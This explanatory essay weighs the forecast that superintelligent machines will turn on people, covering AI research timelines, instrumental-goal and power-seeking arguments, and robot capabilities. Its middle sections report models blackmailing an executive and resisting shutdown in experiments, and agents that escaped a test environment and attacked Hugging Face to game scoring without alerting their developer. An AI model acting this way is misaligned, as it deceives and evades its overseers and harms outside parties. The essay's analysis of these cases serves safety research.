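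The starting point of that calculation is uncertain. METR found that in the first half of 2025, experienced programmers took 20 percent longer when they used AI tools. It then tried to repeat the experiment, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new data unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Kokotajlo took 1.04 from this research as a lower limit on the present speed-up. If that figure is correct, the end of the calculation moves two years later, to the spring of 2030.

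METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main cause of the change in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. When they extended recent trends in several ways, most of the results put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will equal top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

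In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November. They mostly concluded that the model was wrong. A forecaster with more confidence in it could have concluded that METR's estimate was probably too high, especially since METR itself would not have been surprised by 1.3. Mowshowitz, who had expected fast progress before METR's assessment, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

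The group is right to change its forecast when the evidence changes, and it explains its reasons unusually clearly. But dates that move by two years or more within a few months cannot be accurate to within a year, so the group's ranges are a better guide than its middle estimates. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that automated coding would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. That range covers nearly all of the fifty years in the popular forecast.

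### Research that AI cannot yet do

Direct tests of AI as a researcher have produced weaker results than the trends suggest. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. The human method lets an AI system teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models also overstated their results, which is a particular problem in research because each experiment builds on the last.

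This is only one invention, and newer models have since replaced the two tested. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

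All of this is consistent with METR's findings, because much of a laboratory's work consists of well-defined jobs that AI can speed up while people choose the direction. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a success rate of 46 percent for delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but its staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

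The share of the work still left to people limits the feedback. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The limit disappears only when AI can do that last tenth as well. The tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues are therefore more relevant to an intelligence explosion than another rise in programming scores. A clear success on several such tasks would be strong evidence that the limit will soon disappear.

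### From better AI research to superintelligence

Even if AI takes over AI research, it would still have to become superhuman at other things, and Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment contains no evidence about whether it would. Skill at medicine, diplomacy or war may depend on real-world data, which can be collected only as fast as patients recover or negotiations take place. The AI Futures Project admits that its model converts ability at AI research into general ability only roughly.

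Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take this idea further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

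Their point about institutions applies better to some parts of the forecast than to others. A hospital or ministry may need years to reorganise its work around a new system, but an AI company can start using its latest model the day training ends. Slow institutions elsewhere would therefore do little to delay the company's own research, though they could delay the collection of data from other fields, the construction of chip factories and the spread of AI into jobs where it has real power.

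Superintelligence could still arrive by the late 2040s without an explosion. If AI reaches human level in the early 2030s, the step to superintelligence could take fifteen years and finish by then. In December 2025, before METR's assessment, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within one year and a 60 percent chance that it would do so within three. Companies also keep adding computers, so progress doesn't depend on software alone. Davidson expects automated research to make progress much faster even if the pace then stops rising. A low r would slow the step and give people more time to respond, but only a ceiling on AI's general ability or a decision to stop would prevent it.

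## Testing the claim that superior machines would turn against people

A machine far more intelligent than any person could still be harmless, so the popular forecast also requires that it act against people. In the 1990s, arguments that it would do so relied mostly on comparisons with evolution, competition and war. Later writers argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Since 2025, experiments and several real incidents have made it possible to check some of these arguments against what AI systems do.

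### Warwick's reasons

Warwick argued that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, and that machines more intelligent than people will therefore dominate them. In his interview with Christopher, he made the more careful claim that something both more intelligent and more powerful would most likely be "in the driving seat".

That version is harder to dispute but proves less. A machine more powerful than humanity could rule it, but whether it would try depends on its aims. The comparison with animals is a poor guide to those aims. People keep farm animals because they want meat, milk and wool. A machine needs none of these, and if it does every job better than people, it has no use for slaves either. The human farms Warwick predicted are therefore one of the less plausible ways for things to go wrong.

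Warwick also tended to read human motives into machines. In a 1997 *New Statesman* review of *March of the Machines*, John Durant objected to a passage in which Deep Blue shows Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match that it is the better player, then deliberately lets him win the match. Deep Blue searched for good moves and had no means of forming such a plan.

The book has a better argument about machines that modify themselves. Suppose one program in a thousand happens to resist being switched off, and people retire half of the others every year. After ten years only about one of the other 999 is left, so about half of the survivors resist shutdown, although nobody designed them to. This is natural selection, and it works only if people leave the resistant programs alone. At present developers choose which versions of an AI system to keep, and they would discard one that refused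 to stop. But they can't discard a version for misbehaviour they don't notice, so their choices could also favour one that misbehaves when nobody is checking.

Warwick's remaining reason was military competition. In his 1997 article, he expected that the side with the more intelligent system would win a war, and that a country that switched off its own machines would be very vulnerable. This gives governments a strong motive to hand decisions to machines, as some already do with autonomous weapons. But it doesn't explain why the machines would then turn on the people they were defending.

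### Joy, Moravec and the marsupials

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these worries to a much wider audience. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage in which Moravec compares people with the marsupials of South America. Moravec wrote that after a land bridge joined the continent to North America, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

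Some of the natural history is doubtful. Several of South America's large marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived, and opossums survived and spread north as far as Canada.

A bigger weakness in comparing robots to an invading species is that mammals compete because evolution has shaped them to survive and leave offspring, whereas companies decide how many robots to make and what they are for. Robots would resemble an invading species only if they could own property, keep what they earned and build more robots for their own purposes. For that to happen, people would have to grant robots those rights or fail to stop robots from taking them.

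Even if the comparison holds, it supports a forecast that robots would displace people. Moravec's robots would not set out to destroy people, just as the northern mammals did not set out to destroy the marsupials. People might still die out, but slowly, through economic failure, and governments would have many chances to intervene. They could, for example, adopt Moravec's tax on robot companies, which he thought could support people "perhaps for a long while".

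Joy also worried that a robot able to build copies of itself might quickly get out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He doubted that engineers would get the design right, since he had spent his career trying to make software reliable and thought people overestimate their ability to design things. His doubt is a good reason to expect accidents, but a weaker reason to expect machines that work against people, because most faulty software simply stops working.

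### Kaczynski's dilemma and Bringsjord's reply

The passage that troubled Joy most was by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people with bombs in a 17-year terror campaign. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Machines can do everything better than people, so they do all the work.
2. Either the machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control of them.
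3. If the machines decide, humanity is at their mercy, because people come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off.
4. If people keep control, it belongs to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else. The elite may kill the rest, let them die out or look after them like domestic animals.
5. Either way, most people lose their freedom or their lives.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, replied in 2008 that this reasoning is fallacious and that Joy's case against robots fails. He agreed that the future might be dark, but said nobody could know this from Joy's argument.

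The problems are in steps 3 and 4. Kaczynski admitted that nobody can guess how machines would behave if they made all their own decisions, which doesn't imply that they would behave badly. Depending on the machines would leave people unable to stop them in an emergency. That is serious, but it would not give the machines a reason to do harm. Step 4 is about what powerful people might do. Bringsjord accepted that danger, and advised fearing what some people may do with robots rather than the robots themselves.

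Bringsjord also thought engineers could keep control in a way Kaczynski had not considered. He and his colleagues were working on robots that would act only after proving, in a formal logic of duties and permissions, that a code approved by people allowed the action. Such a proof needs a program whose rules and aims are written out explicitly. Today's neural networks learn theirs from data, and nobody can yet read them off reliably, so the method doesn't suit them. Bringsjord's doubts about machine intelligence are also out of date. He pointed out that no machine could converse as well as a sharp toddler, and argued that fifty years of failed effort were a reason to doubt that minds are computers at all.

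### The argument from instrumental goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out much of the modern argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It does not assume that machines would have human motives or resemble an invading species. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A system can be extremely good at reaching its goals whatever they happen to be.
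2. Many different goals make the same things useful, such as staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and gaining resources. These are *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues because they help it reach other goals.
3. Training may give an AI system goals that nobody intended. Such a system is *misaligned*.
4. A misaligned system of great ability would therefore tend to have reasons to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off, and to take resources that they need.

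The first premise counts against Warwick, since it means that great intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. It also means that we cannot assume a very intelligent machine would be wise and kind.

The third premise depends on how developers train neural networks. They reward behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains a delivery system by rewarding it whenever the records list a parcel as "delivered". The system might learn to deliver parcels or to get them marked as delivered. As long as the system cannot change the records itself, the company cannot tell which goal it has learned.

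Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger argument in *The Problem*, written on behalf of MIRI. They argue that superintelligence is very likely to show goal-directed behaviour and to pursue the wrong goals, and that building it with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that wrong goals are very likely rather than just possible. Critics can accept that training sometimes produces unintended goals and still expect developers to find and correct most of them, or expect the remaining errors to be small.

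### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed the claim about instrumental goals mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects rewards.

A small example gives the idea. A machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or it can stay on and choose among n others. Suppose the reward for each final state is a random number drawn in the same way. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the chance that the machine does best by staying on is

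n / (n + 1)

With nine other states, the chance is 90 percent. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where one choice leaves an agent with all the options another would, or equivalent ones, plus others. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

The result is correct, but it is about the number of possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. In the example, one random goal in ten makes switching off the best choice, but a developer who wants a machine that stops on request will try to train exactly that goal. The theorem doesn't show how often this works. It also assumes an agent that always finds the best action, although Turner later extended the result to many less perfect ways of making decisions.

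David Thorstad, who also doubts the intelligence explosion, criticised this and similar theorems in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), mainly for establishing too little. In Turner's sense, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and a person gains some by learning to drive or saving money. An AI system would have to pursue far more power than this for humanity to permanently lose control, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that one would. Using the theorems in a forecast requires separate evidence about which goals training produces and how far systems will go to achieve those goals.

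### Whether a machine needs a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that being clever is different from wanting something. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people evolved an urge to dominate because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and that AI has no reason to share this urge because it did not evolve that way.

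This is a good answer to Warwick but a much weaker one to Omohundro and Bostrom, who already agree that intelligence does not determine goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the standard reply, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though it has no survival instinct or feelings about people.

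LeCun answered Russell that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine a goal like "fetch the coffee" without safeguards. A robot with the goal "fetch the coffee unless someone tells you to stop" has no reason to resist being stopped, and anyone can write that goal down. But developers don't write goals into a neural network; they train it. A robot gets the same reward under either goal whenever nobody says stop, so training has to include enough varied cases in which someone does for the robot to learn the difference reliably. The disagreement is therefore about how well training works, which researchers can test.

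### Experiments with models that resist

The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic. They had 16 models from different companies handle email at an invented firm. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model later that day with a system that has different aims. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over aims, the models almost never tried blackmail.

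These are not estimates of how models behave in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues built the scenario so that blackmail was one of very few ways to prevent the replacement, and they put the compromising secret where the model would find it. They reported no case of such behaviour outside experiments. In another version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is worrying because good behaviour in an obvious test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

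Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. It gave models simple math problems and told them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more, since it had also been told to finish the problems. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on a wider range of models, and some still interfered. Confusion therefore explains much of the original result, but probably not all of it. The remaining cases look more like a strong habit of finishing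 tasks than a wish to stay alive.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, criticised this research more broadly. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, in which scientists relied on striking anecdotes, read too much into them and often worked without proper controls. The comparison is fair for some of the experiments. Contrived situations are still useful because they can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how often it will happen.

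### The attack on Hugging Face

An unstaged incident provided evidence in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They formed a hierarchy in which a lead agent assigned jobs, and about 700 joined the attack.

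*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had written and done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

The agents were trying to do well on the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that within hours of finding each other, they had found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make the answers look honest. This is an extreme case of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. Some of the problems may have been impossible, and 93 percent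 of the problems the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 percent.

The attack was much closer to Omohundro's argument than to Warwick's. The agents took what they needed from a company that had nothing to do with their task, and they didn't need to be hostile towards it to do so. They also showed little will to survive. Axios reports that agents near the end of their runs volunteered or accepted requests to give up their own chance of success for experiments that might help the others. An agent that protects itself only to further a goal would be expected to make this sacrifice when doing so furthers the goal more.

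In many cases the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their assignment. One agent noted this, added that the task was impossible and that others were already attacking, and concluded that it should continue. Some agents showed signs of restraint. One decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", though it went on using access it should not have had. Another stopped a fellow agent from emailing a real person.

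A handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. This weakens Andrew's hope that some machines would stay on people's side. A thousand copies of one or two models may act more like a single agent than like a thousand independent ones. People at OpenAI were also slow to notice their agents' role. By Forlini's account, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

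Several facts limit how far anyone can generalise from the incident. The models, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products and sometimes with far more computing power than customers get. The 1,200 agents were at most about 6 percent of those in the test, although many of the rest may never have found the message board. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. The outside investigators saw only part of the episode and used AI systems to read the records. Those systems sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong.

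### Accident or misalignment

*AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic described four incidents in which its models acted against real computer systems without permission, during security exercises that were supposed to be isolated.

In a letter to the US Congress, Anthropic said that such incidents were best explained by a faulty test set-up and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

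A faulty set-up explains how a model could reach real systems, but whether it excuses the model depends on what the model had grounds to believe. If the model mistook a stranger's computer for part of the exercise, it was wrong about where it was. If its reasoning identified the computer as real and outside the task, as often happened at OpenAI, the fault lies in what it had learned to pursue. Better isolation would have prevented the damage in both cases without correcting the model's behaviour.

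*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, describes groups of agents that gained resources and internet access, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group. It also mentions an incident in which one of Anthropic's models manipulated people during a security test. Yudkowsky and Soares see these events as support for their book, which warns that superintelligence would kill everyone.

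The incidents make part of their argument more credible. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that unintended goals, concealment and coordination among AI systems had appeared only in contrived experiments, but that is no longer true. However, the agents were pursuing a test score, and the investigators reported no plan by the lead group against humanity. Hacking a company for a better score is serious misconduct, but it is very far from killing people on a scale that threatens humanity.

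Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, took a position between the two in November 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" and was even inclined to prefer the values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, to those of an average person. But he was very worried about future models. These views are compatible because most of what a model does for its users can be helpful while a small share of its behaviour, under unusual pressure, is not, and that small share is what would matter in a system with great power.

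### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's assessment of the danger has become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the chance that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" in summer 2026.

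In support of the new rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects nearly everything they do. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment. On this argument, a catastrophe would require several failures at once.

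Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less trust in the safeguards and in the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

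The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR had for its study of AI research. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. A company that wanted to hide bad news would be unlikely to have let this review appear, but the reviewers could not check Anthropic's evidence themselves.

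Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by speeding up AI research. But it said the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Nobody yet has a good replacement for the argument from limited ability. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a high score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of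 their training to improve safety.

METR's reason matters more than its verdict for a forecast about superintelligence. If today's models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, they will become less safe as their abilities grow, unless alignment and monitoring improve at least as fast. The low risk of 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what a superintelligent system would do. The July incident is also a poor guide, because developers now know about the fault and have strong reasons to correct it before their systems become much more capable.

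## Checking whether hostile machines would have the means

A hostile machine would still need a way to harm people. In the popular forecast it uses robots, so the forecast depends on how capable and common robots become, unless the machine could kill on a large scale without them.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but found it difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. Reasoning has proved easier to automate than perception and movement, even though people find reasoning harder.

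Moravec used evolution to explain why machines can match people at abstract reasoning more easily than at seeing and moving. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so thoroughly that people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, and people are still clumsy at it, so a machine needs less computing power to match them.

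A second explanation, which has become more important now that AI systems learn from examples, is that people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning but haven't recorded what their fingers feel when they open a jar. Scott Kuindersma, who worked for many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently. If missing data is the main problem, robots could improve quickly once many of them are at work and recording what they touch.

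On either explanation, success at reasoning is a poor guide to progress in robotics. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 gives almost no information about when a robot will carry a box up an unfamiliar staircase. The Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming* says it is far easier to make a robot that writes bad poetry than one that can clean a toilet. People could therefore still be doing most manual work years after a superintelligent program is built.

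### How a robot turns pictures into movements

Many of the most advanced robots now use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into commands for the robot's motors. Google DeepMind introduced this kind of model in 2023. Before that, engineers had to program by hand the steps of a task such as fetching a drink.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model built by the start-up Physical Intelligence. It works roughly as follows.

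1. Up to four cameras supply images of the present and the last few seconds, and sensors report the position of each joint.
2. A written instruction gives the whole task, such as cleaning the kitchen, and the next step, such as opening the fridge door.
3. A second network can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture shows details that the words leave out, such as where to grip the handle.
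4. The main network interprets all this, and a smaller part of it produces the next 50 motor commands.
5. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those commands, then looks again and calculates new ones. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so they revise their movements two or three times a second.

Physical Intelligence's model learns by predicting the movements in recordings of robots at work, many of which were steered by people. The company included failures and clumsy attempts, and labelled recordings by speed, quality and mistakes. When the model is in use, the operator asks for the highest quality and no mistakes. Without the labels, the model could get worse when the company added more recordings of mixed quality.

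### What robots can do, and where they fail

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI of the evidence on 14 tasks, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots are much better at getting around than at handling things. Robots already deliver meals, inspect underwater pipelines and haul ore from remote mines. Handling things requires more precision, since a robot can safely cross a room ten centimetres off course but can't pick up a glass with the same error.

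Robots handle objects well where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best warehouse robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and the work passed inspection 99 percent of the time. But no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen or assembled flat-pack furniture. One robot could open a door with a key, but its makers showed it opening only locks it had practised on. Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people.

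Humanoid robots still have trouble even with stairs and doors. Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, an American robot maker, whether their companies' best humanoids could manage any staircase or doorway. Hurst said "Not reliably," and Kuindersma did not think the problem was "totally solved". One reason is that most of these robots learn where to put their limbs but not how hard to push. Their limbs are stiff and heavy, so a small error can break something, and many robots move slowly to avoid this.

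Such systems usually fail at tasks missing from their training data, but π0.7 sometimes succeeds. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 percent on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot.

Their best evidence comes from having the model fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms from which they had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, about as often as ten expert operators steering the same arms through the task for the first time (80.6 percent). The operators in its training data had usually tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the large arms.

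A more famous result is less certain. The model could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone asked it to, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then used this coaching to train a component that gives the instructions itself. They admit that their data are so varied that they can't always tell which tasks are new to the model. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that the company later found small amounts of relevant training data that may explain the air-fryer result.

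Success rates of 60 to 80 percent are impressive in research but too low for practical use. If a job consists of five new tasks and the robot has a 70 percent chance of completing each, it will finish the job only 17 percent of the time. A robot attacking people in unfamiliar buildings, while they blocked doors and threw furniture, would constantly face new tasks.

These limits may not last, because much of the problem is software. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that existing robot bodies are "incredibly capable" when a person steers them remotely. If he is right, much better control software could make robots already in service far more useful, and their makers could send it out as an update. But most of the experts Quanta consulted thought robots would also need better hardware, such as hands with a sense of touch.

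### Thousands sold, few at work

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted humanoid robots for the first time in 2026. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025 and notes that people often have to operate them remotely. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, says in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that many did no productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to collect data for AI. Carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant.

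The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000. About 69 percent of the robots went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres, leaving fewer than 8,000 for factories, shops, warehouses and tourism.

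Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100, 22,000 and more than 30,000 for the same six months. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an even higher figure from a Chinese industry body. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since the federation's figure of 7,000 covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres and leaves out consumer and military models.

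Agility Robotics, which listed its shares in November 2026, has published some of the clearest figures on the cost of humanoid robots. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports that the company's filing shows contracts worth $300 million to supply 1,000 of its new Digit robots for three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. The materials for the previous model cost $125,000, so a customer's payments would cover them in 15 months, before Agility pays for assembly, repairs and research. Most of the 1,000 robots have yet to start work, since Agility plans to introduce the new model in the first half of 2027.

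Battery life is another limit. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots last about two hours on a battery, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground. Black notes that the new Digit works longer between charges than its predecessor. People trying to stop hostile robots could start by cutting off the electricity they need to recharge.

### Musk and Huang against the roboticists

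Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expects its Optimus humanoid to become the biggest product ever made. He has suggested that it could cost as little as $20,000 and be on sale to the public by the end of 2027. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that humanoids would match human ability that year. Both men assume that the methods behind chatbots will also give robots humanlike movement. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050.

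The idea has some support, since π0.7 was made by combining a language model with a large collection of robot data. But Huang's date was wrong. That same month, Musk said that only some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories. Both men also sell things that a robot boom would make more valuable.

Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who doubts that machines would seek to dominate people, is nearly as sceptical about humanoids. He said in January that none of the companies building them knew how to make them smart enough to be useful, and he argues that methods that work for language do not work for robots. Hurst considers it a basic mistake to expect more training data to solve the problem. He thinks robots will not do useful work in homes for ten years. His view is more credible because he helped found a company that sells humanoids, but its robots move bins in warehouses, so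 it loses little when he doubts that home robots are close.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, writes that even after a technology works, it "really does take decades, essentially a human lifetime" to deploy enough of it to reshape the world's economy. Companies still have to build factories, train repairers, satisfy safety inspectors and persuade customers.

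The doubters have the better case about the next few years, but their arguments do not rule out capable robots by 2050. Ten years from now is 2036, earlier than Moravec's date for human-level robots. Brooks's history describes technologies that people designed, built and sold at a human pace, so it would be a weaker guide if superintelligent programs ran the factories.

### One robot for every thousand people

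A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of robot production. Suppose machines could become a physical force in their own right when there is one capable robot for every thousand people. This threshold is arbitrary but easy to picture, since a city of a million people would have a thousand robots. With a world population of about nine billion in the late 2030s, reaching the threshold would take about nine million robots.

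To estimate the present stock, take MIT Technology Review's figure of roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 and IDC's 25,000 for the first half of 2026, and assume that the second half matches the first. That makes about 65,000 by the end of 2026. If the share that went to practical work was about a sixth in 2025 and a third in 2026, the total at work is a little under 20,000. The time needed to reach nine million is

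years = doubling time × log₂(9,000,000 / present stock)

Starting from 20,000 robots, the stock has to double about 8.8 times. But most of these robots do one simple job, often with human help. Perhaps 1,000 at most can handle varied work, and starting from that number, the stock would have to double about 13.1 times.

| Doubling time | Year reached from 20,000 robots | Year reached from 1,000 robots |
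|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2031 | 2033 |
| 1 year | 2035 | 2040 |
| 2 years | 2044 | 2053 |
| 3 years | 2053 | 2066 |
| 7 years | 2088 | 2118 |

To reach the threshold before 2050, the stock has to double at least once every 2.6 years if it starts at 20,000, or every 1.75 years if it starts at 1,000. Starting at the lower number delays the date by five years if the stock doubles every year, but by thirty if it doubles every seven years.

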